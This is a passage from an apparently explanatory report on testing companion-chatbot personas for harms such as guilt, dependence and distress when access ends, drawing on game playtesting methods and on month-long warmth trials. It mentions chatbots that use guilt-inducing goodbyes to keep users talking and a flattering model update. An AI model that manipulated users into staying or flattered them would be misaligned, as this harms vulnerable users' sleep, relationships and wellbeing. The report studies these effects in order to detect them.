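Weigert Petersen, Thomsen and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Onboarding Phase of Free-to-Play Mobile Games*, used several of these methods on the same people. They wanted to improve the first few minutes of play, when free games lose many of their players. Twenty-one women and seven men, aged 20 to 37, each played about seven minutes of a puzzle game (*Candy Crush Jelly Saga*), a strategy game (*WinterForts*) and an arcade game (*Pogo Chick*), in varying order. Sensors recorded their skin conductance and heart rate variability as they played.

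After each game, players drew a graph of their experience, with time on the horizontal axis and how positive or negative it felt on the vertical axis. They then filled in a questionnaire on flow, commented on a video of their session, drew the graph again and filled in a second questionnaire.

The sensors picked out the most events, and players explained them during the replay. In *WinterForts*, for example, 15 players showed a rise in arousal when they counter-attacked an enemy. In the replay, players said they were annoyed because the game had taken control away from them, a reaction that a designer might have mistaken for excitement. In *Pogo Chick*, deaths produced the most frequent response, and 24 of the 28 players said that dying repeatedly had frustrated them.

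During the replay, 79% of *WinterForts* players said that the music had improved the game. The sensors could hardly have detected this, because the music plays throughout and there is no single moment at which a reading would jump. A persona's warmth also runs through every reply, so a tester who relies on peaks could miss it.

The graphs are harder to interpret. For two of the games, a little over 40% of players' graphs looked much like the average sensor curve, but for *WinterForts* only 17% did. The researchers found no explanation for the low figure. There was no strong reason to expect a match, though, because the graphs showed valence and the sensors tracked arousal.

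Weigert Petersen and colleagues suggest dropping the questionnaires to shorten the session, which took about an hour and a half. That makes sense for a studio looking for faults to fix. A company choosing between a warm and a neutral companion should keep at least a short questionnaire, because it needs figures it can compare. The questionnaire scores broadly matched what players said. *Pogo Chick*, the game that frustrated people most, scored 2.04 for negative experience, against 1.52 for *Candy Crush Jelly Saga*. The study didn't test which method led to better changes, so it doesn't show how useful each one is to a designer.

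### Adapting the method to a companion

A user can't think aloud while talking to a voice companion, because the companion would hear her and reply. She could think aloud while typing to a text companion, but a researcher would then be listening to a conversation she might only have in private. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, acknowledges that even a researcher listening by telephone may push people towards answers that make them look good. People confiding in a companion have more to be embarrassed about than doctors making a diagnosis. In the experiment by Lucas and colleagues described earlier, people were less afraid of disclosing things when they believed no human was on the other end.

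It is better to let the user have the conversation alone and go through it with her afterwards. Ji and Rau did this with a voice assistant in a study that Hertzum reviews, showing people the written chat history instead of a video to save time. Sessions took about 19 minutes, the same as when people commented during use, and produced a similar number of remarks. But a transcript leaves out tone of voice, and a sentence such as "I'll miss you" can sound playful or needy. The tester should therefore have the audio ready for moments where tone matters.

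The interview can wait from bedtime until the next morning. Ohnemus and Biers, also in Hertzum's review, had some people comment on a recording straight after their tasks and others 24 hours later, and found no difference in how long they talked or how useful designers found the comments. But that study had only 30 participants and was about usability, and it is less certain that people remember a passing feeling as well the next day. Still, in a morning interview the user can also say how she slept.

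In a study of frail older people using an email program, Franz and colleagues had to stop three of five replay sessions because participants found it stressful to watch their own mistakes. Hearing themselves cry about a bad day could upset people much more. Users should be able to skip any passage, read instead of listening, and delete parts before the tester sees them. The tester should record how much each person removes, since the deleted passages may be the most emotional.

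In one possible session, the user first practises by commenting on a short recorded chat about what to cook. That evening she talks with the companion alone, and marks the affect grid before and after. The next day she goes through the transcript, stopping wherever she likes. The researcher also stops her at the reply to her bad news, the goodnight, any sensor peaks and a few random points. At each stop the researcher asks an open question, saving more pointed questions for the end so that they can't influence her earlier comments.

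| Topic | Open question during the replay | Question at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | "What did you want to do at this point?" | "Did you feel pushed to do anything, or not at all?" |
| Guilt | "What do you remember feeling when it said this?" | "Did anything it said make it harder or easier to leave?" |
| Feeling understood | "What did you make of this reply?" | "Where did it understand you, and where did it miss the point?" |
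| Reluctance to stop | "What was on your mind just before this goodnight?" | "When did you first think of stopping, and what happened then?" |

The researcher should tell her that it is fine not to remember and that she shouldn't guess, as Gow and colleagues told their players. They also gave players a list of 20 words for feelings to help them name what they felt. To make the list, they had asked 45 people which of 33 words described feelings they regularly had in games, and chose from the most popular. "Frightened" and "angry" came last and were left out. A company that chose its words by popularity would miss the rare, strong feelings it most needs to know about. It should include words such as "guilty" and "trapped" along with pleasant ones, and give the same list to users of both versions. Some people may then say "guilty" only because they have seen the word, but this would also happen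 among users of the neutral companion.

Suppose the user pauses at the goodnight and says, "I thought that was sweet, and then I felt bad about going, so I told it about my mum." The coder labels this as guilt, with the companion's line about missing her as its object. The tester checks the recording and finds that she talked for another twelve minutes. Her comment and her behaviour together are much better evidence than either alone. The coders should see her remarks without the companion's lines, because those would reveal which version she had used. Two coders should code the same sample so that the tester can calculate their agreement.

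Most published interviews are with people who were already using a chatbot. For *My Chatbot Companion* (2021), Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 users of the companion app Replika. The users described relationships that began in curiosity and deepened as they confided more. Many felt better for it, though some worried about what others would think. In 2024 Siddals, Torous and Coxon interviewed 19 people who had used general chatbots for their mental health, and most described benefits, including better relationships with other people. Such interviews are a good source of topics for a test. But people who agree to talk about a companion are likely to be the ones it suits, and neither study had a comparison group.

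### What people do not notice, admit or foresee

In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour and offer a plausible theory instead.

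Ericsson and Simon replied that such studies make people guess by asking about things they never attended to, and that these guesses don't discredit reports of what people did attend to. Both sides agree that people can't reliably report an influence they didn't notice, so if "I'll miss you" keeps a user talking without her noticing, no interview will uncover it. She can say what she felt when she heard the line, but only a comparison group can show whether it kept her talking. A report of guilt is therefore fairly good evidence of distress, but a user's saying that the line didn't affect her is poor evidence that it had no effect.

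People also hide what they do notice. Some of the Replika users Skjuve and colleagues interviewed feared being judged, and an adult may not want to tell a researcher that she looks forward to an app all day. In a 2007 review of surveys on sensitive subjects, Tourangeau and Yan found that people admit more, for example about drug use, when they answer on paper or a computer than when an interviewer asks. The tester can therefore put the questions about attachment on a form that the user fills in alone before the interview. Users may also exaggerate their attachment to oblige an interviewer who is visibly worried about it.

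Dependence is the hardest of the three harms to ask about, because before release it mostly lies in the future. To answer "Would you miss it if it were gone?", people have to predict a need they have not yet felt. People are bad at predicting even needs they know well. In a 2008 experiment by Sayette and colleagues, smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would want one in a later session when they were craving. Someone who has spent one pleasant evening with a companion has even less experience on which to base a prediction. Repeating the interview over several weeks could at least show when a participant starts to mind missing an evening.

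### What expert testers add

An expert, such as a clinician, a persuasion specialist or a conversation designer, uses the unreleased persona directly and looks for problems. Game studios do something similar when a specialist plays a game and checks it against a list of heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as whether the player always knows the current goal.

To evaluate a companion, each expert could work through the same situations: confide a loss, try to leave five times, ask whether the companion loves them, mention a sister who disapproves of it, and come back after a week away. They would note every reply that worries them and how serious it is, without knowing which version they are testing. They should finish their notes before talking to one another. There should be several experts, because in 1990 Nielsen and Molich found that individual evaluators noticed only between 20% and 51%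 of the known problems in an interface. Weigert Petersen and colleagues warn that experts' opinions are subjective, and cite a comparison on a mobile game in which experts found usability problems but missed detailed ones that emerged when ordinary people played.

Experts are most useful where users' reports are least reliable. A user may take a persona's guilt-inducing goodnight message as kindness, while a specialist in persuasion can recognise the technique and point to the sentence that uses it. Experts can also object to problems that nobody thought to include in a grader's policy. Some of OpenAI's testers did this when they felt the flattering update of April 2025 was slightly off.

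Experts are much less help in judging how a persona will affect other people. An expert is paid to be there, is looking for faults and can easily close the app, so her feelings are a poor guide to those of someone who lives alone. If a clinician says that "I'll miss you" would weigh on a widower, the company should treat this as a prediction, recruit some widowed people and pause the replays of their sessions at that line to ask about it.

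## Planning a test that lasts for weeks

After one evening, a user can't say whether she will come to depend on a companion, and an expert can only guess, so the company has to follow people for weeks. Game studios also follow players over time, but their tests are usually shorter than a persona test needs to be, and the studios often mainly want to learn whether people will keep playing.

### How studios follow players

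In a longitudinal playtest, the same people play at home over several days. In *Playtesting multiple days of gameplay*, Flint suggests using one to find out whether players enjoy a game more on day one or day five, and why they leave after a good first impression. PlaytestCloud runs five-day and seven-day tests for studios, according to its *Longitudinal studies*. In a diary study, players also write a short entry after each session. Studios can run diary studies themselves, and PlaytestCloud's *The dos and don'ts of in-house diary studies* draws on a how-to talk by a researcher from the studio Ubisoft Blue Byte.

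Repeated sessions are useful because people are poor judges of things they have never experienced. In Polygon's *The time I tried to ruin Halo 2*, a researcher recalls testing whether players understood a system for matching them with opponents online. They did, but they also offered opinions, and the team "treated those opinions as truth rather than as guesses", although the players had never used real matchmaking. Such systems later became a standard feature of online games.

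For larger tests, a studio may run a closed beta, giving an unfinished game to a limited group of outside players. Developers can learn things from the beta's telemetry that they hadn't thought to ask about. Gameranx reports that players in the *Halo 5* beta earned a medal every few minutes, far more often than the designers had expected. Mobile studios often release a game in one or two countries first. A company could release a companion this way, but it would be testing the persona on ordinary users, so it should run a trial beforehand.

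*Gameplay Metrics in Game User Research* (Drachen, Canossa and Sørensen, 2013) explains that a game can record almost any action, such as opening a door or firing a gun, so the hard part is deciding what to record and why. It recommends combining these records with questionnaires, interviews and observation. *TRUE Instrumentation* (Schuh, Gunn and colleagues, 2008) describes TRUE (Tracking Real-Time User Experience), a system Microsoft built for this purpose. Researchers choose the events that matter, such as a player's death. The game logs each event with its circumstances, and short questions appear during play. The log links to video, so a researcher who sees many deaths in one place can check how players rated that stretch and then watch what happened.

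FirstLook's *How System Era got feedback at scale* describes a newer tool that does something similar. Responses to its in-game surveys include each player's progress, so the studio doesn't have to ask how far they got. Small studios may struggle to copy this, since developers interviewed for *Pre-Release Experimentation in Indie Game Development* (2024) said collecting and analysing telemetry takes a lot of their time.

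A companion app could use the same arrangement. When a conversation runs past the bedtime a user gave at the start of the trial, the app could ask the next morning, "Did you mean to talk that long?" It should ask the same question after some ordinary evenings. Otherwise users would soon learn that the question means they stayed up too late, and might change their behaviour.

### What hours of use can show

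The best evidence from games is against treating long hours in telemetry as a sign of harm. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) used play records for 38,935 adults, obtained from the publishers of seven games. The players answered three surveys, two weeks apart, about their feelings and their satisfaction with life. The researchers tested whether people who played more than they usually did felt better or worse over the following two weeks.

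They found that playing time had almost no effect on wellbeing. An extra hour a day was associated with a rise of about 0.03 points on a 13-point scale of feelings, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.16. They estimated that the average player would have to play ten more hours a day to notice any difference. Players' reasons for playing mattered somewhat more. Wellbeing tended to rise after people played because they wanted to and to fall after they felt pressure to play, though the evidence for the fall was weaker.

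Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, studied 703 American adults who had between them spent more than 140,000 hours on 150 Nintendo Switch games. Again, hours did not predict wellbeing, but players who felt that gaming fitted well into their lives tended to have higher wellbeing. As Scimex's *Stop game shame* notes, the study did not test cause and effect. People who are content may view their hobbies more favourably.

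A company that flagged everyone who talked to its companion for more than an hour a day would therefore probably flag many contented users. It would also miss someone who talks for fifteen minutes and then lies awake. But the game studies don't prove that long hours with a companion are harmless, because they report averages, which can hide a badly affected minority. An hour with a companion may also replace a call to a sister, whereas an hour of *Gran Turismo* replaces television. The company should record hours, as well as when people talk, whether they meant to, and what they gave up.

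### Length, payment and comparison groups

The trial has to last longer than the novelty of the persona. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions had lost most of their early lead in engagement by the twentieth session. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of social media posts and interviews, also suggesting that early comfort is a poor guide to later effects. Questionnaires that ask about the past two weeks need to cover at least two or three such periods to show a trend, so six weeks of use is a reasonable minimum. Vuorre and colleagues warn that their two-week intervals could miss effects that fade sooner or build up more slowly.

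A longer trial gives people more time to drop out and the company more time to change the product. The company should freeze both versions of the companion for the whole trial, including the underlying model. Even that won't stop users from noticing changes. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, some users complained that a companion's personality was drifting although the model version had stayed the same.

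The company must also decide whether to require people to use the companion. Required sessions ensure that everyone gets to know the persona and make the groups easy to compare. But they hide compulsive use, because someone who can't stay away looks the same as someone who is there for the fee. Optional use can reveal the difference. PlaytestCloud's *The 29 hour playtester* describes a week-long test that required only 15 minutes of play a day. One player submitted a single recording that was 29 hours long. If the test had ended each session after 15 minutes, this player would have looked ordinary. The recording alone can't show whether the player was delighted, couldn't stop or had forgotten to turn it off, so someone had to ask the player.

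If participants choose how much they use the app, some will barely open it. The main comparison should still include everyone assigned to each version, however little they used it. Comparing only heavy users could mislead, because the warm version may attract different people to heavy use than the neutral one does. It seems best to require a few short sessions at the start and make use optional after that. The company should pay people for answering questionnaires, but never for talking to the companion during the optional period.

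Comparing the warm persona with the neutral one shows what warmth does, since the two versions are otherwise the same. But if people lose an hour of sleep with either version, the comparison will show no difference. A third group without a companion would reveal the loss. People in that group may be disappointed. They may also turn to ChatGPT instead, so the company should ask all three groups about their use of other chatbots. A third group also makes the trial more expensive, because each group needs enough people to detect the differences the company cares about.

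### Ratings, memory and dropout

Affect grid ratings from before and after a conversation can easily make the companion look more helpful than it is, because people who open the app at a low moment would probably have felt somewhat better soon anyway. Comparison with the neutral group helps, because its members also start talking when they feel low. Ratings can also interfere with the conversation. A form that appears after every goodnight may prompt a user to put her phone down, and the company would then underestimate how long the persona keeps people up. The company could ask for ratings on a randomly chosen half of the evenings.

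Prompts at random times of day can show how users feel between conversations. A user may be calm every evening but miserable at work the next afternoon, or she may be thinking about the companion during a meeting. People without a companion can answer the same prompts, so all three groups can be compared. The prompts should come from a separate app, since a message from the companion would remind users of it. People skip prompts when they are busy, asleep or upset, so the company should check whether one group skips more than another.

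Memory lets a companion refer to earlier conversations. Turning it off makes the sessions more alike and easier to compare, but it may remove much of what people get attached to. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests over GPT-4o, cites research by Banks suggesting that deep attachment can form quickly as people confide in a companion and build up a shared history. A company that plans to release the companion with memory should test it with memory. It can then compare the warm and neutral versions fairly, but it would need extra groups with memory turned off to measure how much of the warm version's effect depends on memory.

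Some people will drop out no matter what the company does. Lysto's *Analyzing the data from your longitudinal playtest* lists ordinary reasons, such as schedule conflicts and forgetting to take part. In a persona trial, people may also leave because the companion upset them, and a company that analyses only those who stay will miss that harm. Suppose each group starts with 100 people, and 30 leave the warm group but only 10 leave the neutral one. Those who stay average 60 in both groups on the WHO-5, the wellbeing score out of 100, so the versions look equal. If those who left would have averaged 50, the averages for everyone who started would be 57 for the warm version and 59 for the neutral one.

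A company can't know what the people who left would have answered, but it can test how much their missing answers could change the result. Vuorre and colleagues did this after only 21% to 40% of each game's players returned for the second survey. The estimated effect of play became positive when they assumed that the missing players felt one or two points worse than expected, and negative when they assumed one or two points better. A company should run the same analysis and report how much better or worse than expected the missing people would have to feel to change its conclusion.

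The company should also distinguish between users who stop using the companion and users who leave the trial. A user who deletes the companion in week three can still answer questionnaires in week six, and the company should pay her for answering them.

### Why the trial needs an ending

Distress may appear only when access stops, and dependence is hard to see while the app is always available. Companies also change personas after release, either by choice or because a regulator requires it.

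In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions without warning, after the Italian data protection authority had raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. After protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* gives 13 February 2026 as the scheduled date of its final shutdown.

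The Harvard study that Boles describes compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of these updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT communities. Many users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts expressing this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that, in both communities, people who wrote about their chatbot as a partner they were attached to showed more signs of poor mental health and more often wanted the old version back.

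Angry customers also post about products they merely liked, so the researchers had to distinguish grief from disappointment. In an earlier paper, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing their companion, a favourite app, a pet and several other things. On a 100-point scale, users expected to be about as disappointed by losing the app (75.4) as by losing the companion (74.9). But they expected to mourn the companion (64.0) more than any other product (a favourite brand scored 46.6), though less than a pet (74.8). The team also read 100 of the Replika posts that software had labelled as sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

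In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases in which a company had changed or withdrawn a companion. They analysed the 19 that had enough data, using about seven million Reddit posts and comments. Right after a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11.5%. If 10 posts in 1,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 11 would do so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough that there may have been no change. The rise was larger when the change took away something the relationship depended on. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations or keep using the old model for a while.

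All this evidence from Reddit has the same weaknesses. People who post about their companions are probably more attached than most users, and nobody measured how they were doing before they first used one. Do and colleagues also mostly chose events that had already provoked complaints. The evidence is enough to justify testing an ending, but the company can't use it to estimate how many of its own users would be upset, or whether warmth would make them more upset.

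Experiments offer some guidance on how to end access. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. If the update made the companion cold, expected mourning averaged 50.6 out of 100, or 39.0 if users could go back to the old version. If the update changed nothing, the option to go back raised expected mourning from 8.5 to 16.2, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Like the *Halo 2* players, these users were guessing how they would feel.

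Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people actually lost access to an AI character, and those who were warned felt less loss. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of communities of companion users, found more closure when users had chosen the ending themselves. It also found that no platform had deliberately designed an ending. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that companies have few established norms for winding down a companion.

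### A schedule for the two companions

The company in the example could run a trial that randomly assigns people to the warm companion, the neutral companion or no companion. It would tell people before they agree to take part that access may be interrupted and will end.

| Week | What happens | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has a companion yet | Wellbeing, loneliness, sleep, usual bedtime, contact with family and friends; random prompts begin in all groups |
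| 1–2 | Companion users talk for at least ten minutes on four evenings a week | Affect grid before and after half of the sessions; first dependence scores |
| 3 | Use becomes free | Who opens the app without being asked, when they stop, and whether they meant to talk that long |
| 4 | Use stays free, but access fails for two days | Attempts to open the app; mood and sleep during the gap |
| 5–6 | Free use without interruption | Main questionnaires at the end of week 6, covering these two weeks |
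| 7 | All companion users hear that their companion may stop, change or stay the same | Change in mood and use after the notice |
| 8–9 | In each companion group, a third lose access, a third switch to the other version and a third keep theirs | Sadness, sleep, use of other chatbots, contact with other people |
| 10 | Everyone may have one last conversation, unpaid, and then access ends | Who comes back; interviews |
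| 14 | Nobody has had the companion for a month | Final questionnaires |

The separation distress scores of Kirk and colleagues are ambiguous because they rose mainly in the final week. The two-day gap is meant to avoid this problem by showing the company how people react to a short absence while they still expect the companion to return. The gap comes in week 4 so that the main questionnaires cover two weeks with normal access.

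From week 5, the company can also ask each week how much people enjoy the companion and how much they want to talk to it again. PlaytestCloud's *Survey questions for examining retention in your playtest* has a suitable five-point item, from "not at all interested" to "extremely interested" in playing again. The company has reason to worry if people enjoy the companion less but still want to talk to it just as much, and if this pattern is stronger with the warm version.

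Everyone gets the same notice in week 7, so people who keep their companion have the same worry as those who lose it. The notice may upset them, as the offer of a way back seems to have done in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, but it should do so equally in all three parts of a group. Switching the neutral users to the warm version helps test whether the change itself upsets people. If they are as upset as those who switch from warm to neutral, users may dislike any change, and the loss of warmth isn't the main cause.

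Two weeks is about the shortest useful period after the change. In the data from Do and colleagues, stress rose immediately, then eased so slowly that it would have taken about 15 days to return to its earlier trend. Someone who is sad for three days and then sleeps well has had an ordinary reaction to losing something she enjoyed. The company should be more concerned about people who are still sleeping badly in week 9, or who have moved their evening conversations to another chatbot.

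The woman with the sister might call her sister once in week 0, not at all in weeks 5 and 6, and twice in week 8, after losing access to the warm companion. One person's calls could change by chance or because of a sister's birthday. But if calls to family rise among the people who lost access and stay flat among those who kept it, the companion was probably replacing some of those calls.

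## What month-long trials of chatbot personality have found

Two four-week trials from 2025 tested how a chatbot's persona affects users. MIT and OpenAI gave people ChatGPT with different voices, while the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford gave people one model at five levels of warmth. Neither trial detected an effect of persona on wellbeing, but their results differ on whether the persona made people more attached to the chatbot.

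### Three voices and three kinds of topic

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to discuss a personal topic each day, such as what they were grateful for, a non-personal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology, or anything they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people, who were to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers measured the four outcomes described earlier, from loneliness to problematic use.

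*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, even though the chatbot and its users behaved differently from one condition to another. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, voice seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, although the advantage faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. In that version, personal topics also seemed to make people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open conversation did.

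The later version of the paper does report that people who used the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever version of the chatbot they had. Participants chose how much to use it, so long use may harm people, or people who are already struggling may talk for longer. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also tended to score higher on dependence and problematic use.

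The early result for voice was probably due in part to how the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. Some versions kept people talking longer than others, so time spent was partly a result of the persona. Adjusting for it can distort the comparison, unlike adjusting for something fixed before the trial, such as age. Suppose an engaging voice has no effect on loneliness, but even sociable people enjoy it enough to talk for ten minutes a day, while only lonely people type for that long. If researchers compare the ten-minute users in each group, the voice users will be less lonely, and the voice will seem to have reduced loneliness. This is another reason to compare everyone assigned to each version and to treat time spent as an outcome.

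The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants were a little less lonely and socialized slightly less by the end of the month. Either change might have happened anyway, for example because people tend to join a study when they feel worse than usual.

People also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, roughly what the researchers had asked for. That adds up to less than two and a half hours over the month, a total that someone who talks to a companion every evening could pass in a week. The lack of a difference between voices is therefore fairly good evidence about brief daily use, but poor evidence about heavy users, the people a companion company most needs to worry about.

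### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary a persona as a pharmacologist varies the dose of a drug. They had language models write test conversations in which each reply came in two forms, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. Another model scored the examples, and the researchers kept the best 89%. They then trained the direction v, introduced earlier, to tell the two kinds of reply apart. For each pair, training minimised

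−log σ(dβ[Δ(warm) − Δ(cold)]).

Here Δ is the change in a reply's log-probability when the program adds d × v to the model's activations. The program randomly sets d to +1 or −1, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. When d is +1, the quantity shrinks as adding v makes the warm reply more likely and the cold one less likely. When d is −1, it shrinks as subtracting v does the reverse, so the same vector can make the model warmer or colder.

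The researchers trained 32 such directions and chose one that changed warmth strongly but reduced coherence only a little. They tested it on 297 people, who rated ready-made conversations and a live one at settings from λ = −1.5 to λ = +1.5. Six rating scales measured warmth (for example, cold to warm and tool to friend), and three measured coherence. People also ranked replies from different settings without being told which was which. Perceived warmth rose linearly with λ, so each step up was about as noticeable as the last. The team dropped the two extreme settings, which had lowered the model's scores on standard ability tests more than the others had, and kept −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

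The researchers also compared steering with written instructions. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, for instance to talk like a close friend, the strongly steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, while models given their persona through instructions shifted by about 4 points. A company that sets its persona through instructions, like the one in the example, should expect some users of the neutral version to make it warmer by asking. The company can score transcripts for warmth to measure how often this happens, but should still count those users in the neutral group.

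In the main trial, the researchers assigned 2,028 people to the five settings, with about 400 in each. They also assigned each person to either discuss emotional topics or debate UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Dropout was low and did not differ between the groups, so unhappy users leaving one version are unlikely to explain the results.

### What people liked and what they missed

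The table compares the two warm settings (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1). Differences are in points out of 100 unless marked otherwise.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 on average | Advantage shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | Little change in the gap |
| Mood after emotional conversations | +2.5 | Mood benefit declined with the warm versions |
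| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell with all versions, faster with warmth |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose with all versions, faster with warmth |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | No significant change after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 at the end | No weekly measure |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Measured before and after |
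| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant | Measured before and after |

The warm versions' advantage in engagement shrank as their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session and those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. People seem to have tired of the warmth and got used to the coldness. Their views on usefulness didn't change in the same way, so general boredom with the study is an unlikely explanation.

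Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at the moderate warmth setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. Users may enjoy a chatbot that takes an interest in them but be put off by one that claims to have lived a life. Only five settings were tested, so the exact peak could be on either side of 0.5. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sat at about 0.28, already fairly close to the peak.

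A curve like this can mislead a company that compares only two personas. If its warm companion is no more engaging than the neutral one, warmth may have no effect, or the writers may have made the persona too warm, past the curve's peak. Testing a third version with milder instructions would help distinguish these explanations. The milder version could also be the riskier one, because people became most attached to the setting they liked best.

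Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions. Each additional unit of λ added 0.6 points a week, so the warmest and coldest settings differed by 1.2 points a week. This difference is small and only just statistically significant. The evidence is much stronger for the average gap of 6 points between warm and cold. Most of the rise came in the last week.

People could tell when the chatbot remembered them, but memory had no significant effect on how much they liked it or on their health, and only a small effect on whether they saw it as a friend. The warm versions also seemed to users to remember more than the cold ones, even when they had no memory. This is some reassurance for a company that can't afford extra groups to test memory, though memory could matter more over a year of long conversations than a month of short ones, because the companion would have more to remember.

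### The goodbye test

Questionnaires can't show whether people would give anything up for a chatbot, so at the end the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a last conversation to say goodbye. Participants earned a fixed wage, so they weren't paid extra for staying. Of those who had used the chatbot for a month, 44% stayed.

Some of the 44% who said goodbye after a month may have done so out of politeness, which people often show to machines. The researchers therefore gave the same choice to the 1,506 people in their other trial, who had used the chatbot for only one session. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. This suggests that around 28% said goodbye after one session, so well over half of the monthly figure may reflect politeness or curiosity. The comparison is rough because the researchers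 recruited both groups from the same pool but did not assign people to them at random.

The test also did not distinguish warm from cold very well. Goodbyes were most common at the moderate warm setting but also common at the coldest one, so the average difference between warm and cold was not significant. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. Some of them may have wanted a friendlier ending.

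The last conversation in week 10 of the company's schedule is a test of this kind. The result would mean more if some people were offered a last conversation with a chatbot they had barely used, to measure how many accept out of politeness. Everyone should also get the same final message, since a plea from a warm companion for one last chat would influence the result.

### One more person in 23

Averages can hide a few people who are becoming dependent, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their individual trends in liking and wanting, measured as described earlier, each went up or down.

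| Liking | Wanting | Name for the pattern | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Aligned engagement | 45.2% |
| Down | Down | Aligned disengagement | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | Healthy satiation | 13.8% |
| Down | Up | Signals of dependency | 23.0% |

The last pattern was more common with the warm versions, with one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm version showed the pattern, compared with 21% of people with a cold one.

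This does not mean that one user in 23 became addicted. The definition does not require lost sleep, failed attempts to stop or any other harm. It uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose enjoyment fell by a point and whose sadness rose by a point counts the same as someone in real trouble. (The researchers also checked the size of the trends.) Wanting was measured by four answers to a single question, the last given when access was ending.

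Fewer people showed both falling liking and rising wanting than chance would predict. Liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%, so 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The actual figure was 23%, which means liking and wanting moved together more often than expected by chance. The pattern was more common among users of the warm versions, but this may largely reflect the average trends, since enjoyment of the warm versions was falling while enjoyment of the cold ones was rising. That is still a reason to be concerned about warmth, but it doesn't identify a distinct group of people who are becoming dependent.

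The figure is also statistically weak. The p-value was 0.025 on a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase, and would be about 0.05 on the usual two-sided test. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a plausible range from no effect to one additional person in 12. The evidence is stronger for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot. Compared with people who debated policy with a cold one, one additional person in 11 showed the pattern (p = 0.002). Emotional conversations with a warm chatbot are closer to how people use a companion, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the topic.

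The company could set a stricter definition before its own trial. It might count people whose enjoyment falls and whose unprompted use rises, both by more than their usual weekly variation, and who also report losing sleep or trying to cut down. Fewer people would meet this definition, but each case would be more worrying.

### What a single session would have missed

A company that had tested these personas for one afternoon would almost certainly have chosen a warm one. The warm versions had their full 11-point lead in the first session, and nothing else would have given the company reason to hesitate. Among people who had only one session, warmth had made no detectable difference a month later to emotional health, social health or interest in AI companionship. Warmth also had no effect on whether they said goodbye.

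Users' beliefs also changed only with repeated use. After a month, users of the warm versions were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious. After one session, the difference was less than 1 point and not significant. A user who believes her companion has feelings has more reason to feel guilty about leaving it, so a short test could also underestimate the effect of a companion saying "I'll miss you".

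Short tests can make a companion chatbot look like a treatment for loneliness, but feeling less lonely just after a conversation is different from being less lonely in general. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which people felt significantly less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, about as much as after talking with another person. The effect appeared again when people had such a conversation every day for a week.

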